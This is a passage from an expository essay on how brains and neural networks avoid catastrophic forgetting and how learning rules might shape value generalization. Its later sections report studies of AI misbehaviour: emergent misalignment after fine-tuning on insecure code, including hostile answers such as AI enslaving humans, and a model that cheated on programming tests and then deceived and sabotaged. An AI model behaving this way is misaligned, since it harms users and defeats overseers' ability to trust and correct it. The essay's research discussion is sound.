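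This shows that spatial memory benefits from ripples, but stopping a ripple also stops activity unrelated to the maze. Igor Gridchyn and colleagues (2020) came closer to testing whether the content of the activity matters. They trained rats to find food in two environments, then interrupted activity only when it resembled the pattern for one of those environments. This impaired the rats' memory for that environment more than for the other.

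In 2025 Hongyu Chang and colleagues found that non-REM sleep in mice alternates between two substates that can be told apart by pupil size. The mice's brains replayed recent experiences mostly when the pupil was small and older ones mostly when it was large. Disrupting ripples during the small-pupil substate impaired memory for recent experiences, but disrupting them during the large-pupil substate had no measurable effect on behaviour.

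If the brain separates new memories from old in this way, the two could be less likely to interfere. However, there was no effect in the large-pupil substate, so the value of replaying old memories is still unproven. These experiments mostly test whether a new memory survives. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, replay also protects old knowledge from new learning. To test this, researchers would need to teach an animal something that conflicts with what it knows, then check the old memory with and without replay.

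In people, experimenters can try to trigger reactivation. Björn Rasch, Jan Born and colleagues (2007) had volunteers learn the positions of pairs of cards while smelling roses. When the smell returned during slow-wave sleep, volunteers remembered about 97% of the pairs they had known the evening before, compared with about 86% without it. That benefit is unusually large. A 2020 meta-analysis of 91 experiments with about 2,000 participants, by Xiaoqing Hu and colleagues, found an average effect of 0.29 standard deviations. The effect was 0.32 for cues during stage 2, a lighter stage of sleep, and 0.27 during slow-wave sleep. Cues during dreaming (REM) sleep or waking had no reliable benefit.

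An effect of 0.29 means that a randomly chosen cued score would be higher than a randomly chosen uncued one about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if cueing had no effect. Cueing therefore has a modest causal effect on memory. Most of these studies did not record from the hippocampus, so they can't show that replay produced the effect.

### Does sleep weaken synapses instead?

In 2003, Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli proposed that sleep has a different function, which is to scale synapses back down. Learning while awake strengthens synapses overall, which uses energy and eventually leaves little room for more strengthening. Scaling them down can help memory if strong synapses shrink less than weak ones, because the pattern that learning created then stands out more clearly.

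In 2017 their group measured almost 7,000 synapses in the mouse cortex with an electron microscope. The area of contact between the two cells was about 18% smaller on average after sleep than after waking, but the largest fifth of the synapses had not shrunk. This supports the theory, but the measurements are only of size, in dead tissue from different animals, and don't show whether the shrinkage improves memory.

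Other experiments found growth during sleep. Guang Yang, Wen-Biao Gan and colleagues (2014) trained mice to run on a rotating rod. Mice that slept afterwards formed more new dendritic spines on certain branches of motor cortex neurons than mice kept awake. The two findings are compatible if most synapses shrink while a few linked to recent learning grow or persist.

Ripples may cause part of the shrinking. Hiroaki Norimoto and colleagues reported in 2018 that silencing ripples in sleeping mice prevented the usual weakening of hippocampal synapses and impaired later learning. Some of the harm from interrupting ripples could therefore come from synapses that remain too strong rather than from lost replay. Only experiments that target the content of the activity, as Gridchyn's did, can distinguish the two explanations.

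### Protection inside the cortex

The cortex may also protect its own synapses. Simple synapses lose memories quickly. Suppose 10,000 synapses can each be only strong or weak, and every new memory rewrites a random 10% of them. A given memory then leaves a trace in 1,000 synapses, ten times the typical random variation of 100. Each later memory overwrites a tenth of what remains, so the trace falls to the level of that variation after about 22 more memories. If each memory rewrites fewer synapses, the trace lasts longer but starts out weaker.

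Stefano Fusi and his colleagues have shown that synapses with several timescales store memories far better. In a 2016 model by Marcus Benna and Fusi, a synapse's strength is like the level of liquid in the first of a row of connected beakers. The beakers get larger along the row, and the tubes between them get narrower. Learning pours liquid into the first beaker, and some of it slowly flows into the others. If new learning drains the first beaker, the others partly refill it. The memory trace then fades in proportion to one over the square root of time, and the number of memories a group of synapses can hold grows almost in proportion to the group's size.

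The physical counterpart could be a chain of chemical changes inside the synapse, or a spine that becomes stable. In 2009 Gan's group found that most new spines that form as mice learn a movement disappear, while a small fraction lasts for months, perhaps for life. Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues (2015) found evidence linking spines to memory. They put a protein into mouse motor cortex that collected in recently strengthened spines and made them shrink when exposed to light. Shrinking the spines that had grown during training on a rotating rod damaged that skill, but shrinking spines that had grown during a different task did not.

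A neuron could also keep memories on separate branches of its dendrites. In 2015 Joseph Cichon and Gan recorded calcium spikes in the apical branches of motor cortex neurons while mice learned two ways of running on a treadmill. The two tasks caused spikes on different branches. When the researchers inactivated somatostatin cells, which inhibit dendrites, the tasks caused spikes on the same branches, and performing one task weakened spines that the other had strengthened.

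Etter describes a circuit that could open and close such branches. Somatostatin cells normally block plasticity on the dendrites. VIP cells, which respond to attention and reward, lift the block by inhibiting the somatostatin cells.

Onasch, Miehl and colleagues (2026) built a spiking network model on this principle in *Assembly-based computations through contextual dendritic gating of plasticity*. Each excitatory neuron has several dendritic branches, and context-dependent inhibition allows plasticity on some while protecting the rest. The same neuron can therefore join several overlapping groups, each through its own branch, without erasing earlier connections. In a task that combined sight and sound, a downstream area of the model learned to separate images that were ambiguous without the sound.

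Inhibition that gates dendritic branches by context is a candidate mechanism for learning without forgetting, according to SyNergy's summary, *How dendrites help neural circuits learn without forgetting* (2026). In the model, gating can prevent interference if the inhibition identifies the context correctly. A brain would have to learn which inhibition goes with which context, and the number of branches limits how many contexts it could keep separate. *Dendritic excitatory-inhibitory balance and branch-specific gating enable selective recall of associative memories* (2026) describes another model, which uses inhibition of branches to control which memories a network can recall.

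### Elastic weight consolidation and replay in machines

Engineers have copied both kinds of protection. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2017, makes important weights hard to change, much as stable spines are. After the network has learned task A, it learns task B by minimizing

L(w) = L_B(w) + Σᵢ (λ/2) Fᵢ (wᵢ − wᵢ*)²

Here L_B is the loss on task B, wᵢ* is the value of weight i after task A, and λ sets how much the old task matters. Fᵢ, an entry of the Fisher information matrix, estimates how important weight i was for task A. For a single output and a squared-error loss, it is proportional to the average squared slope of the output with respect to that weight.

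In the earlier example with patterns A and B, the output for A depends on the first two weights but not the third, so F is 1, 1 and 0 for the three weights. The penalty holds the first two weights at 0.5, and only the third changes, falling to −0.5. The output for B is then 0, as it should be, and the output for A is still 1.

Elastic weight consolidation works less well when every weight matters, or when the importance of one weight depends on the value of another, which F ignores. It also requires knowing when one task ends and the next begins. Gido van de Ven and Andreas Tolias (2019) trained networks on the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, and then tested them on all the digits. Elastic weight consolidation scored about 20%, no better than a network without protection, because after learning each pair the network classified every image as one of the most recent digits. Replaying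 imitations of earlier digits, produced by a second network, gave over 90%.

Replay is also the older method. DeepMind's Atari-playing network, published in 2015, stored its last million frames in a buffer and trained on random samples of them. Successive frames of a game are nearly alike, so training on them in order is much like presenting the penguin alone. In Breakout, the network scored about 317 points with replay and about 10 without it. Kumaran says in R&D World that complementary learning systems theory inspired parts of this design, and that the buffer is a counterpart of the hippocampus.

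The resemblance is limited because the machine stores exact frames and replays them at random. *Can sleep protect memories from catastrophic forgetting* uses a more realistic simulation of the thalamus and cortex. In this simulation, sleep after new learning reactivates old memories along with the new ones and reverses some of the damage to the old ones.

### People forget too

The 1989 comparison exaggerated the difference between people and networks because the volunteers brought a lifetime of learning to the task, while the network started from random weights. French notes later experiments in which networks first trained on random samples from a well-structured domain and then learned more in that domain without catastrophic interference.

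Catastrophic forgetting also occurs in animals. Rats can learn to expect food after 40 seconds and press a lever most at about that time. When experimenters changed the interval to 8 seconds and then back to 40, the rats took as long to relearn the 40-second interval as if they had never known it. Rats that learned both intervals together at the start could later switch between them quickly. According to French, a simple backpropagation network would behave in almost exactly the same way.

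In people, the clearest cases involve movement. *Catastrophic Interference in Human Motor Learning* reports that interference appears under some conditions but not others, as if motor learning consolidates. In 1996 Thomas Brashers-Krug and colleagues had people learn to move a handle against a force, then against an opposite force. People lost the benefit of the first lesson if the second followed immediately, but kept it if the second came four hours later.

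Timo Flesch and colleagues (2018) taught people and neural networks which trees to plant in two gardens. In one garden, the right choice depended on how leafy the tree was, and in the other on how many branches it had. Some people practised one garden at a time, and others switched between them at random. In a final test that mixed both gardens, people who had practised one at a time did better. Networks trained that way forgot the first garden, and needed mixed training to learn both. They forgot less if they first learned, without labels, how the trees varied.

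*The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning in humans and neural networks* describes a mixed literature on how people learn several tasks, in which blocked training helps when a short rule governs the task and interleaved training helps when none does. A person who has found the rule for one task can remember it in words, so learning the next one overwrites little. Learning that builds up gradually without a rule may be prone to overwriting, as it is in neural networks.

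Eleanor Holton, Christopher Summerfield and colleagues (2025) found still closer parallels between people and simple networks. Both learned one rule, then a second, and were then retested on the first. When the rules were similar, both learned the second faster but remembered the first less well. When the rules were very different, both effects were weaker. Some people transferred a lot between the rules and had more interference, while others kept the rules apart and gained less from the first when learning the second. Networks showed the same two profiles depending on the size of their starting weights, which determines how far learning changes their internal representations.

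These results support the idea that interference comes with sharing representations between tasks. People avoid catastrophic interference mostly because they have structured knowledge, several learning systems and some control over what they keep separate. The results are weak evidence that the brain's learning rule differs from backpropagation, because networks trained with backpropagation behave like people when they have similar knowledge and tasks.

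### Losing the ability to learn

A network can also fail in the opposite way, keeping its connections but losing its ability to learn. Shibhansh Dohare, Richard Sutton and colleagues reported this loss of plasticity in *Nature* in 2024. They trained a network to distinguish two ImageNet classes, then another two, and so on through 2,000 tasks. It did not need to remember earlier tasks. Its accuracy was up to 89% on early tasks but 77% on the last, about the same as a linear model.

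Over time, many units stopped responding to any input, the weights grew, and the hidden activity came to vary in fewer independent directions. All three changes make the gradient less useful. The small, random and varied weights at the start of training therefore give a network an advantage that it gradually loses. Late learning also failed after the critical periods described earlier, although there the cause was early deprivation.

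Dohare and colleagues restored the advantage by continually resetting a very small fraction of the least useful units to random weights. This method, which they call continual backpropagation, kept the network learning through thousands of tasks. The steady replacement of dendritic spines could play a similar role in brains, but the resemblance is only suggestive. An adult brain does not need to learn as if it were new, since most of what it learns builds on what it already knows.

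### Language models in 2026

The language models that most people use in 2026 avoid both problems because their weights don't change during use. GPT-6 Astra learned the games of ARC-AGI-3 within its context, with its weights fixed. Developers also give models files of notes and searchable records, which keep facts from earlier sessions. These stores resemble the hippocampus in that they record something after one exposure without disturbing the rest of the network. But the model's weights, which correspond to the cortex, don't learn from these stores unless the developer later trains on them.

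The in-context learning study compares two kinds of learning in neural networks with two kinds in people. Learning in context can follow rules and works better when similar examples are grouped together. Learning in the weights is slow and needs different kinds of examples to be mixed, because otherwise new learning overwrites old learning, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The analogy is useful, but a network loses its context when a session ends, whereas a person can remember a rule.

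Updating the weights with new facts remains difficult. Jessy Lin and colleagues at Meta tested this in 2025 by teaching a language model new facts, then measuring its score on questions it could answer before. Ordinary fine-tuning of all the weights cut that score by 89%. A common method that trains only a small set of added weights cut it by 71%. Their own method stores knowledge in a large table of memory slots. Each input uses only a few slots, and the method changes only those that the new fact uses much more than ordinary text does. It learned the new facts equally well and cut the score by 11%.

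The method reduces overlap between old and new, as sparse codes did in the 1990s and the hippocampus appears to do. Because the rest of the model keeps its dense codes, it loses less generalization than a fully sparse model would. But the tests covered only two sets of questions, and a model that learned from its users every day would make many more changes. The usual way to add a lot of knowledge safely is still to train on a mix of new and old data, which requires the developer to keep the old data and pay to process it again.

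## Does the learning algorithm change how values generalize?

Value generalization is how learned preferences apply in situations unlike those in which the learner acquired them. For example, a child who learned to share toys at home may or may not share food with a stranger. Teaching a network a new preference can change its behavior in situations the training didn't cover, and teaching it a new fact can damage what it already knew. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (De Font-Reaulx, 2023) uses a similar phrase for the problem of predicting the rest of a person's values from a limited sample, but this section is about the learner's own values.

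At least four things could shape how values generalize: the update rule that changes the connections, the training signal (such as a reward), the architecture (including the initial wiring), and the learner's experience. People who argue about whether "the learning algorithm" matters often use the term to mean different items on this list.

### One lesson, several values

Suppose a child helps a friend and feels rewarded. A single unit learns the value of helping as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ is the friend's need and x₂ is the presence of a watching adult. In every episode, the need has strength 1, the adult has strength 2 because adults are hard to ignore, and the reward is 1. Any weights with w₁ + 2w₂ = 1 fit these episodes perfectly, but they give different values for helping when nobody is watching, because that value is w₁.

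| Condition | w₁ (friend) | w₂ (adult) | Value of helping unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, weights start at 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Both weights always change by equal amounts, from 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Exponentiated gradient, weights start at 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| Gradient descent, weights start at 0.5 and 0 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Some episodes have no adult, and the friend's smile is the reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
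| Some episodes have no adult, and the adult's praise is the reward | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |

The first three rows use different update rules, and the value of helping unseen varies almost fivefold among them. The fourth row changes the innate starting point. In the last two rows the child has some experience of helping unseen, and every rule that fits this experience arrives at the same weights, which the training signal alone determines. In this example, then, the rule matters only when experience doesn't settle the value of helping unseen, but a real learner's experience leaves many questions unsettled.

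### Shard theory

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022 that human values come from general-purpose learning driven by fairly simple rewards. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, where Turner was a postdoctoral researcher, gives an example in its summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds, and credit assignment strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as the decision to visit the friend or tell a joke. Over many such events, the person develops what Pope and Turner call a shard, an influence on decisions that becomes active in similar contexts. In their theory, a person has many shards, which make some plans more likely to be chosen and others less likely.

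Their main argument is that the genome could hardly do this directly. A concept such as "friend" or "death" forms during life, at no predictable place in the cortex, so genes cannot specify a circuit that finds it and attaches a feeling to it. They can specify a reward for sugar or a smiling face and leave the rest to learning. If that is right, people are the best available evidence about trained networks, because crude rewards acting on a general learner produced human values that other humans can live with.

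Critics point to twin studies, which find that even political attitudes are partly heritable. Defenders reply that genes can influence attitudes indirectly, for instance by changing the initial wiring or how fast a region learns. That is plausible, but it means that innate structure, and not only rewards, explains some of the attitudes. Critics also object that a learner trained on approval will learn to deceive whoever approves. Defenders reply that deceiving someone once by accident doesn't necessarily strengthen deception, since credit assignment strengthens the computations that led to the reward, and those may have had nothing to do with deceiving.

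If this reply is right, the update rule matters to shard theory, though its proponents seldom discuss it. Precise credit assignment would strengthen the thoughts that contributed to the smile, while a broadcast dopamine signal would strengthen whatever was recently active, so the two could build different shards from the same experience. This would be hard to check in a person, because nobody has recorded the history of rewards that the person's present shards depend on.

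### Innate drives and brain-like AI

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, agrees that the cortex learns almost everything from experience, but he puts much more weight on what steers it. He thinks the hypothalamus and brainstem contain an innate reward function that makes pain bad and eating when hungry good, and that this function guides learning in the cortex and basal ganglia. In his 2025 talk *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, he argues that the reward function is a tiny part of a learning system's code but has a huge influence on what the system ends up doing.

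Byrnes's example is AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing itself. It gets better at winning if a win earns +1 and a loss −1, and better at losing if the signs are reversed. Byrnes also compares a penalty for lying, which sounds wise, with a penalty for getting caught lying, which sounds foolish. They are the same penalty, because it can only apply when somebody notices the lie. The last two rows of the table give similar examples involving praise and smiles.

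Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how such signals could differ between species. Human drives direct attention to other people's faces, voices and behaviour, which a child needs to learn language and social skills. Young birds that depend on their parents may have signals that make them follow their parents. This partly answers the argument from the genome, because an innate circuit that responds crudely to faces could train the cortex to care about people without locating the learned concept of a person.

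Byrnes is worried about a brain-like AI that learns from rewards (reinforcement learning). One part of it predicts how good a situation is, another chooses actions, and both use a learned model of the world to plan. A language model first learns to predict human text, so it picks up human ways of behaving more or less directly. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes calls the two "profoundly different" and rejects the inference that brain-like AI will be decent because language models are. *Foom & Doom 2*, from June 2025, predicts that unless there is a conceptual breakthrough, brain-like AI will pursue its goals without caring whether people live or die.

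The argument about reward functions is strong. The sharp distinction between two kinds of AI is less secure, since developers now use a lot of reinforcement learning on language models too, and one reply to Byrnes's talk argued that it is already mainly responsible for aligning them. His pessimistic forecast also requires not only that rewards matter, but that nearly all the reward functions people are likely to write would produce callousness. The best counterexample is the human reward function, which Byrnes agrees leads to compassion at least some of the time. He has a sketch of how it does so, and says that it needs much more experimental data.

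Byrnes's case rests on two differences between his brain-like agent and a language model, the training signal and the architecture. It doesn't depend on how a synapse gets its error, so it would be unchanged if the cortex turned out to run exact backpropagation.

### Values as concepts learned from culture

Beren Millidge, who co-wrote the work on prospective configuration, gives a third account in *Computational anatomy of human values* (2023), though he warns that it is "almost certainly incorrect in many aspects". In his view, values are mostly linguistic concepts that the cortex learns by prediction, much as a language model does, from what people around us say and do. Innate rewards dominate when someone is hungry or in danger. Once those needs are met, rewards become sparse and the person relies on a model, learned from the surrounding culture, of what people *should* do.

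Feelings about one concept then spread to others with similar patterns of activity. Suppose the reward system learns a value for each concept from its pattern, and two patterns of equal length have a cosine of 0.2. By the overlap formula for interference, learning that the first concept has a value of 1 gives the second a value of 0.2. If years of hearing the two mentioned together raise the cosine to 0.8, the second concept's value rises to 0.8, although the person has learned nothing else about it. Millidge uses this "bleeding" to explain propaganda, and why logically independent political opinions tend to occur together.

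A network trained on similar text should therefore form similar value concepts, and Millidge thinks current language models already have. He is less certain that reinforcement learning can be made to attach the system's motivation to those concepts. His account is weakest at this step. A person can understand kindness and not care about it, and psychopathic traits are partly heritable, so learning a culture's concepts can't fully explain human values. Babies also show social preferences before they understand much language.

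### The case that the rule hardly matters

The accounts of values from shard theory, Byrnes and Millidge differ on rewards and culture, but none bases its main argument on the update rule. There is a good case for leaving it out. The alternatives to backpropagation that perform well on large tasks mostly do so by approximating the gradient, so they should find similar solutions. Changing the reward turns a program that wins into one that loses, and no known change of update rule has a comparable effect. In the small example, a few informative episodes eliminated the differences between the rules.

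Networks with different weights can behave identically. In the two-weight chain, feedback alignment ended with two negative weights, while backpropagation would end with two positive ones. The product is 2 in both cases, so both networks double every input.

However, a large network has many more weights than its training data can determine, so many settings of the weights fit the same examples but can behave differently elsewhere. Which setting training reaches depends on the starting weights, the order of the examples and the update rule. The update rule therefore has an influence in the unfamiliar situations that value generalization is about, but only experiments can show how large it is.

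### The same task learned by different rules

In *Beyond accuracy*, Liu, Ghosh and colleagues (2022) came close to isolating the effect of the learning rule. They trained recurrent networks on three tasks: recognizing digits that arrive as a sequence, producing a pattern over time, and judging whether two stimuli separated by a delay match. They kept the data, objective and architecture the same. One set of networks learned by backpropagation through time, and the others used e-prop with symmetric feedback, Murray's rule with random feedback, or a rule that adds local chemical signals between cells.

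Training accuracy was mostly comparable, but the gap between accuracy on the training data and on new data was larger with the biologically plausible rules, and it varied more across random starting points. Networks trained with these rules tended to settle where the loss had high curvature, and higher curvature went with a larger gap. Intuitively, this is because new data shift the loss slightly. If the minimum moves by 0.1 along a direction with curvature c, the loss rises by ½c × 0.1², which is 0.05 when c is 10 and 0.5 when c is 100.

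To see why an approximate rule might end up in a steep valley, write its estimate of the gradient g as

ĝ = ρg + e

where e is at right angles to g and ρ is the fraction of the true step that the rule takes. Near a minimum with curvature c, an exact step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the bottom by 1 − ηc. If ηc is greater than 2, each step overshoots to a point farther away than before, and the network cannot stay there. For the approximate rule the factor is 1 − ρηc, as long as e doesn't point in the steepest directions. With ρ at 0.1, the network can remain in a valley ten times as sharp. Liu and colleagues measured values of ρ between about 0.02 and 0.3, and proved a limit on the curvature that grows in the same way as ρ shrinks, for a network with one output and one training example at a time.

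They then trained networks with the exact gradient but multiplied each step by ρ. These networks also approached steep regions and generalized worse, so much of the difference seems to come from taking shorter steps along the gradient rather than from errors in direction. An approximate rule can't simply raise its learning rate to compensate. If its updates have a cosine of 0.1 with the gradient, it needs steps ten times as long to match the progress of exact steps, and such steps caused numerical overflow in the simulations. A learning rate that starts high and falls later in training might help, and Liu and colleagues speculate that serotonin could control something like this in the brain.

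This is good evidence that the learning rule can affect generalization when nothing else changes, but it is little evidence about values. The networks were small, curvature was only loosely related to generalization, and the tests used new examples of the same task, not different kinds of situations. The networks also had no preferences that could generalize.

Engineers have found related effects with optimizers. In 2017 Ashia Wilson and colleagues constructed a classification problem that ordinary gradient descent solves perfectly on new data. Adam and similar methods, which rescale the step for each weight, fit the training data just as well but do hardly better than guessing on new data. On this problem they give equal weight to a useful feature and to many accidental ones, much as the rule in the table changes both weights by equal amounts. The problem was designed to produce this failure,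 so it shows that the failure can happen, not that it usually does. Razvan Pascanu and colleagues argued in 2025 that optimizers affect what kind of solution is reached as well as how quickly, and that engineers should choose them with that in mind.

### When narrow training changes conduct broadly

The clearest experiments on value generalization in networks have kept backpropagation and changed the data. In early 2025 Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for code and the reply contains an undisclosed security flaw. The fine-tuned model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. On a selected set of open questions, about a fifth of its answers were misaligned, meaning hostile to people or harmful, for instance saying that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. On a broader set of questions,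 the fine-tuned model's rate was about 6%. Betley and colleagues call the effect emergent misalignment.

In a control experiment, the user in each example asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The model learned to write the same flawed code but did not become broadly misaligned. The update rule and the replies were the same in both experiments, so the difference in generalization came from the apparent intention behind the replies.

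Follow-up studies produced the same effect by training models on bad medical advice and risky financial advice, and with reinforcement learning as well as imitation. Researchers at OpenAI found a pattern of internal activity, associated with morally dubious characters in the original training text, that grew during the narrow training. Artificially increasing this activity produced misaligned answers, and training on a few hundred harmless examples reversed most of the misalignment. Anthropic reported later in 2025 that a model that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive and sabotage in other settings. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable prevented most of the deception and sabotage, though the model still cheated.

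These results support Millidge's kind of explanation. The text a model first learns from links careless or malicious acts with a type of person, and narrow training moves the model towards that type instead of teaching it one isolated habit. The results are also the best evidence for the view that data matter more than the learning rule, since changing the context in the examples was enough to turn the effect on or off.

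But one follow-up suggests how the learning rule might matter. Anna Soligo and colleagues asked why a model doesn't just learn to give bad medical advice and otherwise stay the same. They could produce such a model only by penalizing changes in its behaviour on other subjects. Without the penalty, training led to the broad solution, which was more robust to random disturbances and had a lower loss for a given size of weight change, measured by the sum of squares. As with the claims about whether brains follow a gradient, the measure of size may matter here, and a learner with a different one might favor the narrow solution. That is a guess, but an experiment could test it.

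### Do people generalize like this?

The evidence about people is older and mixed. In the 1920s Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave more than 10,000 schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. The correlations between a child's honesty in one setting and in another were only around 0.2, so one explained about 4% of the variation in the other. Later analysis of the same data found a modest general tendency towards honesty. Criminologists also find that persistent offenders usually commit many kinds of offence.

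Neither finding is a true counterpart of emergent misalignment, because nobody trained these people in one kind of wrongdoing and then measured the rest of their conduct. Persistent offenders' varied crimes could all come from poverty, temperament or the people they spend time with. Training people in serious wrongdoing would be unethical, but milder experiments have varied how an act is described. Christopher Bryan and colleagues reported in 2014 that young children helped more after an adult talked about "being a helper" than after an adult talked about "helping". This resembles the effect of context on the fine-tuned models, where the same act implied something different about who was acting.

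There is also reason to expect people to generalize less wildly than language models. A language model has learned to imitate millions of writers, and a little training can change which of them it resembles. An adult has one long history, other people who react to sudden changes, and several learning systems that can keep a new habit separate from older ones. These are differences in experience and architecture, so even a large gap between how people and models generalize would be weak evidence about the effect of the update rule.

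### An experiment that would isolate the rule

A better experiment would both vary the learning rule, as Liu and colleagues did, and measure something like values, as Betley and colleagues did. It would fine-tune copies of one pretrained language model on the same examples, in the same order, with the same loss. Some copies would learn by backpropagation and others by a rule that estimates the gradient differently, such as evolution strategies. Training further copies with exponentiated gradient descent would test the effect of how the size of a weight change is measured, separately from credit assignment.

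Betley's insecure code and its classroom version would make good training sets. The experimenters could add a set in which two reasons for a choice always coincide, such as an answer being true and the user liking it, and test the models on cases where the reasons conflict. This would test the table's question about helping when no one is watching, at a realistic scale.

All copies would need to reach the same training loss, since a model that has learned less from the training will also generalize it less. Some copies should use exact gradients with shortened steps, as in Liu and colleagues' control, to show whether a difference comes from the direction of the rule's updates or only from their length. Each condition needs many training runs, because the thousand answers from one model are all affected by the same chance variation in its training. If the rate of misaligned answers varies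 between runs with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, ten runs per rule give the difference between two rules a standard error of about 2.2 points, which is small enough to distinguish a 10-point gap from chance but not a 3-point gap.

The gap between update rules should be compared with the effect of changing the context of the examples, which Betley and colleagues found to be large. If rules matched for loss and step length differ by much less than that, the update rule has only a minor influence on how values spread, at least in fine-tuning. If they differ by as much, the brain's learning rule matters to whether human values are a good guide to those of trained networks. Fine-tuning starts from concepts that backpropagation has already built, so a second version of the experiment would have to train models from random weights with each rule, perhaps on the 10 million words of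 BabyLM's smaller track. That would be harder, because such small models may not have preferences consistent enough to measure.
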